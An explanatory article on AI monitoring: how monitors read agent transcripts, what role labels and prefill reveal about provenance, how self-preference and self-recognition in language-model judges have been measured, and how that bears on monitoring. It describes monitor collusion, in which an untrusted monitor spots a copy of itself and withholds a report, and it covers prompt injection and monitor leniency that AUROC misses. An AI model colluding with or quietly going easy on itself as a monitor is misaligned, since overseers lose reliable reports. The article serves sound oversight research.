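# Self-recognition and provenance in AI monitoring

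## What a monitor reads and how it can tell who wrote it

AI monitoring means checking what an AI system does while it works, so that a person or program can step in when something goes wrong. Most systems that need monitoring are agents, which are language models that act through tools, for example by running commands or sending email. The monitor is often a language model too. It reads the agent's actions and rates, flags or blocks them. One frontier agent now typically watches another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) point out that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that these monitors have become the main oversight of agents run in-house.

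A monitor may well be reading text that it wrote or could have written. That matters if models judge their own work more leniently, and it matters more if nobody can reliably establish a text's provenance, meaning who or what wrote it and through which channel it arrived. Both problems start with the form in which a language model receives text.

### One stream of tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software has turned into numbers. A chat appears on screen as separate messages, but the model receives one continuous sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used library of open models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". The software inserts markers, called role labels, to show whether a passage comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. These markers are a convention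 that varies between models. Hugging Face compares two models trained from the same base: one has markers only for the start and end of a user's message, and the other has a marker for each speaker. The documentation warns that such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

A hypothetical agent looks after a company's server. Its stream opens with a system message in which the developer describes the job and lists the tools. A marker then opens the user's turn, which contains a request to free up space because the disk is full. The software closes that turn and adds a marker that opens an assistant turn, a passage labeled as written by the model. Hugging Face notes that without this last marker, a model may continue writing the user's message.

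The model writes its reasoning, that a folder of old backups takes up the most space, and then a tool call to delete the folder. It then stops, and the software takes over. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) describes the usual loop for an agent built on gpt-oss, a pair of open models from OpenAI: turn the conversation into tokens, query the model, parse the response, then either run the tool call or finish. In the example, the software runs the command, adds the result (forty gigabytes freed) under a tool label, and sends the whole stream back to the model, which writes a reply telling the user that there is room again.

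Only the stream carries over between those two calls. When the model writes its reply, it reads its own command as tokens under an assistant label, just as it reads the user's request as tokens under a user label. Some of what the model wrote may have been removed by then. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) tells developers to remove the reasoning from past assistant turns when a conversation continues, so if the user asks about the deletion an hour later, the model can read the command but not the reasoning that led to it.

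The labels also indicate how a model should treat the text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes their intended meanings. Text under a user label is external, possibly hostile, and needs a response. Text under a tool label is external content that the model should take into account but never obey. Text under an assistant label is the model's own output, which it should trust and continue from. In practice, the boundaries are less clear. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which proposes a notation for model inputs, lists tool results under both the user role and a separate tool role. The forty gigabytes might therefore reach one model as tool output and another as user input.

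### Scores, thresholds and errors

A monitor has its own stream, separate from the agent's. In the simplest set-up, software copies all or part of the agent's transcript into a user turn in that stream and adds a question, such as how risky the last action was on a scale from 0 to 10. The monitor therefore sees the agent's assistant turns as quoted text inside a user turn, not as assistant turns.

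Developers choose how much a monitor sees. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that review the agent's tool calls and outputs, its written reasoning, or both. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) adds two more choices: whether the monitor remembers what it has already seen, and whether it judges the content of the conversation or the agent's actions. The same paper cites work by Arike and colleagues (2026), which found that monitors often do better when they see less.

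The monitor flags an action if the action's score is at or above a threshold that someone has chosen. At any threshold, the monitor can miss a bad action or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. The miss rate is the fraction of bad actions that the monitor doesn't flag, and the false alarm rate is the fraction of harmless actions that it does.

Suppose a monitor scores seven actions. The three bad ones get 9, 6 and 3, and the four harmless ones get 7, 4, 2 and 1. With a threshold of 5, the monitor misses one bad action and flags one harmless one, so its miss rate is 1/3 and its false alarm rate is 1/4. With a threshold of 3, it catches all three bad actions but also flags half of the harmless ones. With a threshold of 8, it raises no false alarms but misses two of the three bad actions.

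*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same tension in real models. The study gave 22 models a task request with a solution and asked whether the solution contained any misbehaviour. The 3,010 test samples were paired, so each request came once with a bad solution and once with a benign one. Across most of the models, fewer misses went with more false alarms. Open models also consistently missed more misbehaviour than proprietary ones.

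A test set in which half the actions are bad understates the problem of false alarms, because most of what a working agent does is harmless. If ten actions in ten thousand are bad, a false alarm rate of one per cent produces about a hundred false alarms and at most ten real ones, and someone has to review them all.

Because the error rates depend on the threshold, researchers often want a measure that doesn't. The usual one is AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random bad action as worse than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The example has twelve pairs of one bad and one harmless action. The bad action with a score of 9 scores higher than all four harmless ones, the one with a 6 scores higher than three, and the one with a 3 scores higher than two. The bad action therefore scores higher in nine of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75.

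AUROC can miss leniency in a monitor because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the example were halved, the AUROC would stay the same, but a system that still used the threshold of 5 would flag nothing. A monitor can therefore become lenient in two ways. It may get worse at telling which actions are worse, which AUROC detects, or it may lower all its scores, which shows only in the misses at a fixed threshold.

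### Who reviews whom

The simplest arrangement is self-monitoring in the same conversation, where the agent acts and is asked in the next message to rate what it did. Coding agents that review their own changes before submitting them work roughly this way. The model has all the context, and the action under review appears in an assistant turn.

A developer can instead open a fresh conversation, paste the action into a user turn and ask the question there. The reviewer may still be the same model with the same weights (the numbers fixed by training), but the conversation no longer presents the action as the reviewer's own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) uses this set-up as its baseline and compares it with two versions of review inside the conversation. In one, the model writes the action and its rating in a single response, and in the other it gives the rating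 a turn later.

The reviewer can instead be a different model, perhaps from another developer, or an older or smaller one. It lacks some of the context that a copy of the same model would share, and it is often less capable. Using a different model removes the most obvious reason for partiality, although models with similar training may still write and judge alike.

In trusted monitoring, a model that people think is safe, often a weaker one, reviews the actions of a stronger model that they do not fully trust. People need a specific reason to believe the monitor's reports. The Alignment Forum wiki entry *untrusted monitoring* gives the example of a monitor weak enough for people to certify its good behaviour directly.

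This entry is about the alternative, an untrusted monitor, which is usually another instance of the agent's model. Such a monitor can follow convoluted actions that a much weaker model may not be able to follow. The main danger is collusion, where the monitor deliberately reports bad actions as good. Khullar and colleagues describe one form that researchers have worried about, in which a model infers that an action comes from a copy of itself rather than from a test, and so does not report it. This requires a model that can distinguish its own model's text from other text, which is one reason to find out whether models can.

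Large deployments combine several kinds of reviewer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal agents, first with probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), then with a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people.

### Evidence about origin

Style is one source of evidence these reviewers could use to work out who wrote a passage. It includes word choice, sentence rhythm, formatting, and other habits of a particular model. Style remains when the text is copied into a new conversation, but anyone can imitate it, and a light rewrite by another model can remove much of it.

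Labels and position are a different sort of evidence because the software supplies them, not the writer. However, a label records where the software put a passage and does not prove who wrote it. Developers routinely prefill answers, which means placing text in the assistant turn for the model to continue. Hugging Face's documentation explains how to do this and gives a harmless example, in which the developer types the first few characters of a data record to make the model stick to the format. The stream then attributes those characters to the model, and the label does not show that a person typed them.

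The remaining option is a check outside the text. The software that runs an agent can log every token the model produces and every result a tool returns, and someone can compare a disputed passage with the log. A detector can look for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the generating system put into the text. These checks do not depend on judging style, but they have limits. A log can show that the model produced a command without showing whether the model copied it from a web page. And a monitor that receives only a transcript cannot consult the log, so somebody else has to do it and pass on the answer, which the monitor receives as another labeled passage.

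Origin matters because the same words can deserve different treatment depending on who wrote them. In the full-disk example, the transcript might contain the sentence "the old backups can go". If the user wrote it, it is permission, and the deletion is fine. If it comes from a text file the agent found in the folder, it is information that may be years out of date. It may also be a prompt injection, which is text that an outsider plants in a low-authority source to get a model to treat it as an instruction. If it comes from the agent's own reasoning, it is only the agent's opinion. A monitor that confuses these sources will either allow a deletion nobody approved or block one the user asked for.

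A text's authority is separate from how much a model should doubt it. OpenAI's model card sets a fixed order of authority for conflicting instructions: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. How much a model should doubt a text depends on the model's task. According to Ye and colleagues, the assistant label marks text for the model to trust and build on. An agent could hardly work through a task without that trust, but a monitor should doubt the agent's output. When a model reviews its own output within the same conversation, the text it should doubt still has the assistant label, which marks it as text to trust.

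Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell text it generated from text that others wrote. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than equally good output from others. Either could occur without the other. A model might favour a phrasing that it also tends to use, without recognising the text as its own, or it might recognise its own work and still mark it fairly. A strong model that picks its own answers over a weak model's isn't necessarily showing self-preference, because its answers may be better.

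Telling a model that it wrote a text is a separate case, because the claim can be false. Khullar and colleagues distinguish explicit attribution, where the prompt states who wrote the action, from implicit attribution, where the action appears in an earlier assistant turn. They define self-attribution bias as a model rating the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. The action's quality cannot explain the difference in ratings, because the action does not change.

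Researchers can vary the real author and the apparent author independently. Text is on-policy if the model under test generated it and off-policy if it came from elsewhere. Combining this distinction with where the action appears gives four situations.

| | Action stands in an assistant turn | Action stands in a user turn |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewing model wrote it (on-policy) | Self-review in the same conversation | Review by a copy in a fresh conversation |
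| Someone else wrote it (off-policy) | Prefill | Review by a different model |

Developers often test monitors on a fixed collection of actions, because this takes few resources and every monitor sees the same material. Most of the monitors did not write these actions, so the test is off-policy for them. If a model treats its own fresh output differently from another source's text in the same position, a developer who relies on the fixed collection will misjudge how well self-review works.

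## Whether AI judges favour their own work

Most of the evidence on self-preference comes from studies of judges rather than monitors. A judge is a language model that rates or compares answers, usually so that a developer can rank models or produce training feedback without paying people to read every answer. A monitor does similar work, so a bias found in judges could also affect a monitor built from the same model as the agent it watches.

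### News summaries in 2024

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They took 2,000 news articles with human-written summaries from two collections. The summaries are one sentence long in XSUM and a few short highlights in CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 summarised the same articles and then acted as judges.

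In the pairwise test, a judge saw an article with two summaries, its own and one by another model or a person. The researchers asked either which summary it preferred or which one it had written. The score for each question is the average probability the judge gave to its own summary, so random guessing would score 0.5. The researchers asked each question twice, swapping the order of the summaries, because order alone affected the judges' answers. Llama 2 reversed its choice 89 per cent of the time when the order changed, GPT-3.5 58 per cent and GPT-4 25 per cent.

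GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy, and its preference score for them was 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. The two weaker models recognised their own summaries at close to chance, with scores between 0.48 and 0.54. GPT-3.5 slightly preferred its own summaries on XSUM and the alternatives on CNN/DailyMail.

Recognition was much weaker when the judge was given one summary at a time and had to answer yes or no to whether it had written it. GPT-4 answered no for almost every summary. On average, it put the probability that it was the author at 4 per cent for its own summaries and 20 per cent for Llama 2's. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 answered yes for nearly every summary, including those written by people.

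GPT-4 might have preferred its own summaries because they were better. To check, the researchers hired 20 annotators, who made 900 comparisons between the models' summaries. The annotators chose GPT-4's summary over GPT-3.5's 57 per cent of the time and over Llama 2's 63 per cent. Panickssery and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's preference was out of proportion to the difference in quality. These results don't quite support that conclusion, because individual annotators are noisy, and a judge that reliably spotted small differences would choose the better summary more often than the annotators did. The annotators also compared only the models' summaries, while GPT-4's preference was strongest against summaries written by people.

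The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, to see whether the models would also come to prefer them. After training on 500 XSUM articles, GPT-3.5's recognition score on that collection rose from 0.54 to 0.90. Its preference score rose from 0.58 to 0.90, although it had been trained only to identify which summary it wrote. The results for Llama 2 were less clear. The paper reports an accuracy above 90 per cent for both models after training, but Llama 2's average recognition scores range from 0.45 to 0.79.

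Across all the trained models, the scores for self-recognition and self-preference rose and fell together along a straight line. The control runs complicate this result. Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated questions, such as which summary contains more vowels. GPT-3.5 trained to count vowels on CNN/DailyMail scored 0.18 on recognition there and 0.17 on preference, so training unrelated to authorship or quality moved both scores by the same large amount. The researchers count this as another point on the line. A simpler explanation is that the model had learned to pick the summary with more vowels and kept doing so whatever the question was. Similarly, a model trained to pick its own summary may keep picking it when asked which one is better. The researchers say that the correlation does not prove a cause.

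In their last experiment, a note after each summary named its source, either correctly or with the two names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with correct names to 0.32 with swapped ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46. With swapped names, both models therefore preferred the summary labelled as their own, which suggests that the name could outweigh the text. This reversal did not occur on CNN/DailyMail, where GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was still 0.89 with swapped names. The names did not affect Llama 2's preference on either collection.

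### Separating favouritism from quality

To measure self-preference, researchers need to know which answer is really better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the combined verdict of three other models as a reference and subtracts it from the judge's verdict. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3 per cent of the time, but the three reference models chose Qwen's answers 54.5 per cent of the time, so by this measure Qwen showed no bias towards its own work. The reference is imperfect, since it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test cases.

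By this measure, small models were far more biased than large ones. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, had a bias of 41.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for a version with 14 billion. Chen and colleagues advise developers to use larger models as judges.

A judge that favours neither side could also produce that 41.7. A very small model's answers nearly always lose to those of a model with 70 billion parameters, so an accurate judge would almost never vote for them. If the small model cannot tell good answers from bad ones and votes at random, it will vote for its own answers about half the time, and the subtraction will give a large "bias".

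### Replacing one wrong answer with another

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) designed a control for this kind of guessing and used it to rerun four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and of Chen and colleagues.

A judge's self-preference score is the average probability that it votes for its own answer. To decide which answer is really better, the experimenters rely on an oracle, which is the known answer for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, a set of tests for code, and other models for open-ended tasks. The judge's bias is its self-preference score minus the share of questions on which its answer was better by the oracle's standard.

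Let *a* be that share. Let *L* be the judge's average vote for its own answer on those questions, and *I* its average vote for its own answer on the rest, where it should have voted for the other one. Then:

bias = (1 − *a*) × *I* − *a* × (1 − *L*)

Roytburg and colleagues call the first term unearned credit and the second unrecognised merit. Suppose a judge has the better answer on 60 of 100 questions, and votes for itself with probability 0.9 on those and 0.4 on the other 40. Its unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and its unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so its bias is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. Because the two terms can cancel, a judge with a bias of zero may still give itself a lot of unearned credit. The study therefore concentrates on *I*, the vote for the judge's own worse answers.

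In the control, the experimenters take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than an opponent's and record how strongly the judge votes for its own answer. They then replace the judge's answer with answers from other models that also lost to that opponent on the same question, and ask the judge again. This keeps the difficulty and the opponent the same, but neither answer now belongs to the judge. If the judge votes for the replacements as strongly as it voted for its own answer, it was only confused. Self-preference is the amount by which it votes more strongly for its own answer than for the replacements.

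Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, is a good example. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to a chatbot, its answer was the worse one in 324 comparisons, and it voted for that answer with an average probability of 43.5 per cent. The paper gives an updated figure of 22.9 per cent. This is the excess over the control and not a new voting rate, which is clear from other rows of the same table, where the updated figure is negative. Gemma therefore voted for other models' losing answers about 20.6 per cent of the time, and for its own about twice as often. Some of the other results look very different:

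| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answers | Vote for other models' worse answers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, everyday requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, everyday requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general knowledge | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

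The tiny Qwen model was indeed choosing at random. Llama-3.3-70B, a much more capable judge, still showed a clear excess with the control in place. The control also changed the ranking of judges. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest uncorrected rates of voting for its own failed code but the largest excess after the control, so a developer who relied on the uncorrected rates could have chosen the judge that most favoured its own work.

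The paper explains its main figure, 89.6 per cent, in two incompatible ways. According to the abstract, it is the share of measured self-preference covered by the results that remain statistically significant. According to the introduction, it is the share that comes from the judges' uncertainty, and the conclusion accordingly leaves only 10.4 per cent above the control. The detailed results agree with the introduction, since the reductions average about 89.6 per cent over the fifty combinations of judge and task outside news summaries. This average includes reductions of more than 100 per cent for judges that were harsher on their own answers than on others', so it doesn't mean that each judge keeps a tenth of its apparent bias. In 44 per cent of the experiments there was no bias or a negative one, and about half lost statistical significance.

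The retest found no support for the 2024 claim that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favour their own news summaries. On both collections, each model voted for other models' worse summaries about 20 points more often than for its own worse summaries. However, the replacement summaries for GPT-4 came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and they may have lost to the same opponents more narrowly than GPT-4's own summaries did. That could hide some self-preference in GPT-4.

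The same weakness could work in the other direction for Gemma, whose losing answers may have been better than the other models' losing answers. A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because it still thinks that answer is correct. A model that thinks the answer is B will tend to prefer an explanation that ends in B, whoever wrote it. In monitoring, an agent that saw nothing wrong with an action when it took it may also see nothing wrong when reviewing it, even if it doesn't favour its own work.

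Roytburg and colleagues checked this on the tasks with verifiable answers by using only replacements that had made the same mistake as the judge, so that agreement with the answer could not explain the difference. The excess for Qwen2.5-32B barely changed, from 11.6 points to 11.8, while the excess for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 12.8 to 7.9 and the excess for Llama-3.3-70B rose from 4.4 to 13.5. So some larger models seem to favour something in how their own answers are written or argued. The researchers also left out replacements from the judge's own model family, in case judges favour related models too, but this made little difference to the results.

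Asking the judge to reason before voting does not reliably reduce self-preference, although Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) had reported that it does. With the control in place, reasoning cut Llama-3.3-70B's excess on general knowledge from 23.3 points to 9.7, but raised Qwen2.5-14B's excess on mathematics from slightly below zero to 18.4.

### A wider set of models

The judges in the retest are mostly models from 2023 and 2024. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested twenty models, many of them newer, with a different control. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every model's answers to 100 everyday requests on a ten-point scale. The researchers kept only pairs of answers whose scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point, so a fair judge should have had little reason to prefer either. They counted how often each judge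 chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74 per cent of pairs, against a baseline of 43 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19 per cent, against a baseline of 42 per cent. More capable models were not reliably less biased, which contradicts the advice to pick a larger judge.

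The individual figures are less reliable than the spread. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap allowed between answers of "equal" quality, so many "equal" pairs probably weren't equal. The baseline also cannot correct for general popularity. If LongCat writes in a way that most judges like, it will often choose its own answers, but so will the other judges. Separating self-preference from general popularity requires comparing how all the judges rate the same author.

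### Rewording as a remedy

If judges favour their own style, rewording the answers should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this on reading-comprehension questions, where each answer was a choice and a reason for it. When they replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, the judge became less likely to choose that answer when it was wrong. They then had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers would read like the judge's own, but this made the bias worse. Their explanation is that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer it agreed with.

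Roytburg and colleagues retested three judges on the same kind of questions. Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own wrong answers 30.0 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 33.5 per cent, but both voted for other models' wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often. Only Llama 4 Scout favoured itself, by 6.5 points. The other two judges showed no self-preference that rewording could remove. If swapping synonyms makes such a judge vote less often for its own wrong answers, the cause must be something else, possibly that an awkward synonym makes an answer look worse.

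One of Mahbub and Feng's findings does suggest that judges recognise their own work. Their judges reacted more strongly to small edits in their own answers than to the same kind of edits in other models' answers. A general loss of quality would not obviously produce that difference.

The other evidence that rewording reduces bias comes from Chen and colleagues, who had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style. The measured bias of Llama-3.1-8B, when paired with the 70-billion-parameter version, fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. But this measure lacks a control for guessing. Chen and colleagues checked that the rewriting left the content largely intact, but it may still have made the weaker model's answers read better. The reference models would then have chosen those answers more often, narrowing the gap between their choices and the judge's even if the judge favoured its own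 answers as much as before.

Yang and colleagues changed what they asked the judges to do rather than altering the text being judged. The judges picked the better of two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately, and the answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. Compared with scoring each answer on its own, this reduced the measured bias of the most biased models by 31.5 per cent on average.

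This last approach has a practical advantage for monitoring. Rewording a summary is mostly harmless, but rewording a command can change what it does, and a monitor has to judge the command the agent will run.

### Judging choices instead of writing

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the experiment by having models choose ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same list of 200 story constraints, each a single sentence describing an event, a style, a character or a setting. Each model picked the 20 it found most useful for one story, and did so 30 times. The resulting 300 sets of constraints were the material to judge.

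The choices still partly revealed which model had made them. A simple classifier that compared each set of choices with the most similar sets named the right model 50.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A judge could therefore have recognised the taste behind the choices, or at least found it familiar, but not the wording.

Without knowing who had chosen each set, all ten models then rated all 300 from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, dimensionality (roughly, depth) and tellability (whether the story would be worth telling). Many appeared to favour their own sets. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points above the others, GPT-5.5 0.86 and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets among the highest. Two models clearly rated their own sets lower, Grok 4.3 by 0.67 points and the smaller of two Qwen models by 0.90.

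Because every judge had rated every model's sets, Chae and colleagues could estimate how severe each judge was and how good each model's choices were, then test whether judges rated their own sets higher than those estimates predicted. Yang and colleagues' baseline lacks this comparison. Across all ten judges, ratings of their own sets were 0.18 points higher than predicted. Two of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, hardly distinguished between sets, giving at least 81 per cent of their ratings on any dimension to two neighbouring scores. Without those two judges, the difference was 0.003 points.

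The effect disappears partly because those two judges were left out, so the researchers also ran an analysis that kept all ten and allowed each judge its own degree of self-preference. The average was again not significantly different from zero, but the judges varied a good deal around it, with a standard deviation of roughly half a point. The experiment is good evidence that models do not favour their own choices in general, although some of the ten may still do so.

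This result also counts against one explanation of self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) proposed that judges favour text that is familiar, meaning easy for them to predict. A model's own typical choices should be similarly familiar to it, yet the judges didn't rate them higher on average. Familiar wording may still matter, since this experiment didn't include any.

### Telling a judge that the work is its own

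Chae and colleagues then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes wrongly. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of sets that the judge had scored nearly the same in the blind test. Each pair had one set by that judge and one by another model. The judge saw one set at a time, described either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Each set appeared under both descriptions. No model names appeared, so a model's reputation could not affect the result.

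Judges scored sets higher when they were labelled "own" than when they were labelled "other", by 0.29 points on coherence, 0.32 on tellability, 0.53 on originality and 0.57 on dimensionality. The true source of a selection made almost no difference. Under the "own" label, a judge's real selections averaged 4.92 and other models' selections averaged 4.91. Under the "other" label, the averages were 4.50 and 4.48.

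All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as another language model's, but their scores changed in different ways from the blind test. Six raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for work labelled as their own. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's, by 0.34 points, so its seemingly lenient score under the "own" label is its normal one.

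To see whether this would happen with real text, the researchers repeated the test with 90 research proposals that the ten models had written and a separate model had put into a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12 and made no clear difference to expected effectiveness. Because the label raised some ratings and lowered another, it might move a rating of how risky an action is in either direction, and we can't predict which from ratings of stories or proposals.

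Other studies find that judges respond to many kinds of claims about authorship. Chae and colleagues cite Saraf and colleagues (2025), who put model names on blog posts and found that the name Claude raised scores from three commercial judges while the name Gemini lowered them. Claude thus seemed to favour posts under its own name and Gemini seemed to mark down posts under its own, but both may only have been responding to reputation. Reputation may also explain part of the name-swapping result on XSUM, where the notes named the source. Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) found that judges preferred answers credited to an expert, then a person, then a language model, then an unknown author. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that judges gave more attention to the authorship label than to the content.

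The 2024 experiments did not separate the effects of real and claimed authorship. When the names were swapped, the judges' preferences followed the names. Panickssery and colleagues took this as support for the idea that recognition drives preference, but a judge can follow a name without recognising its own writing. In the experiment with story constraints, labels had an effect of normal size even though the same judges showed no general preference for their real work.

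### Current models as graders

Developers have started to check for this before they release a model. Anthropic tests whether its Claude models grade a transcript more generously when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, puts the difference below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for both Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. The older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in between. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists a test of "self-recognition bias" among its honesty tests.

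The transcript test is closer to monitoring than most of the academic work, because the grader reads a record of a conversation rather than a summary or a story idea. But it measures only the effect of a label, so a model could pass it and still favour its own unlabeled work, as Llama-3.3-70B did on general-knowledge questions.

The small result for Opus 4.6 does not necessarily conflict with the larger one that Chae and colleagues found for its successor, Opus 4.7, which raised its scores by 0.28 on a seven-point scale when told that a set of story constraints was its own. Whether a set of constraints would make an original story is largely a matter of opinion, whereas a transcript usually contains facts that limit the scores a grader can justify. If this explains the difference, the bias should affect a monitor least when an action is plainly harmful and most when it is borderline.

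### The bias that remains

Some judges still favour their own unlabeled work after all these controls. In the retest, the excess was between about 10 and 23 points in the clearest cases, and it was most consistent in the larger Qwen2.5 models and in Gemma-2-9B on open-ended tasks. Other judges showed no excess or were harder on their own work. Neither a model's size nor its developer reliably predicts whether it will favour its own work, so developers have to test each model. To apply the replacement method to monitoring, a developer can collect bad actions by the model, find similar bad actions by other models on the same tasks, and compare the risk scores the model gives to each.

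The label effect is easier to avoid, because a developer can leave the label out, but it is also easier to overlook. If the label lowered all of a monitor's risk scores by the same amount, as it roughly did with the story scores, the monitor's AUROC would not change.

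## Asking a model whether it wrote a text

Some judges favour their own unlabelled work, which raises the question of whether they recognise it. The direct test is to show a model a text and ask whether it wrote it. Researchers have done this since 2024, with results that seem to contradict each other.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports the most discouraging results. It tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words, using the same 20 prompts for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then read all 1,000 texts at each length and did two tasks: answer yes or no to whether it had written the text, and pick the author from a list of the ten models.

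### Why 90 per cent is the score to beat

Only 100 of the 1,000 texts at each length were written by the model being asked, so a model that always answers no is right about the other 900 and scores 90 per cent. Relative to that baseline, each correct yes adds one right answer and each false yes removes one, so a model scores above 90 per cent only if more than half of its yes answers are correct.

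No model managed this. The average score was 82.1 per cent on the short texts and 72.3 per cent on the long ones. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never said yes, while GLM-4.5 said it had written nearly half of the texts. The lowest score, 11.4 per cent on the long texts, must be Gemini's, because it was the only model that mostly answered yes there. The average fell on the long texts even though they contain more of a writer's habits and should be easier to recognise. Gemini's change of behaviour alone accounts for more than a third of that drop.

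A model can score below 90 per cent and still have some ability to recognise its own writing. Suppose a model claims 40 of its own 100 texts and 150 of the other 900. It is more than twice as likely to claim a text it wrote as one it didn't, yet only 79 per cent of its answers are right. Bai and colleagues also report F1, a measure that combines the share of yes answers that are correct with the share of its own texts that a model claims. Every model scored below 30 per cent. The model in the example would score 28 per cent, so these scores don't rule out a weak ability either. The results do show that nobody could rely on these models' answers.

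The test also rewards caution, because a model that isn't sure should say no when nine texts in ten are by someone else. GPT-5's written reasoning for one such answer was that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea".

### Naming the author

The models did no better when they had to choose from the list. They named the right author 10.3 per cent of the time for one text length and 10.9 per cent for the other, while guessing would give 10 per cent. (The paper's introduction and results section match these figures to opposite lengths.) GPT and Claude models received 94.0 per cent of the guesses on short texts and 97.7 per cent on long ones, although they had written only 40 per cent of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves.

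When guesses are this concentrated on a few models, a score near 10 per cent is almost inevitable. A model that answered "GPT-4.1" every time would score exactly 10 per cent, however well it could distinguish the texts. The result therefore shows a strong tendency to name a few famous models, but it is weaker evidence of what the models could have recognised without that tendency.

Bai and colleagues looked for the cause of the habit. Telling the models in advance that one of the ten had written the text made little difference. Most of the models weren't confused about their own identity either. When asked, nine always named the right model family, while GLM called itself Claude half the time. But in the reasoning that the researchers examined, from four of the models, the models often described GPT, Claude and Gemini as top-tier and associated good writing with them. GPT-5 attributed one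 text to Claude because the text used the pattern "not merely X but Y", but the text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model in the test.

Some of the models also didn't know their own names. GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake option because, as far as it knew, no such model had been released. A model in that position can't name itself even if it recognises its style.

### Picking the best answer

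An earlier study, *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024), found that models confuse authorship with quality. The researchers adapted the security questions that banks use to identify customers. They asked ten models to write questions whose answers would let them recognise themselves. One question asked for an invented entity with three unique powers, and another asked how many times the letter "e" occurred in a sentence. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose. Each model then had to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

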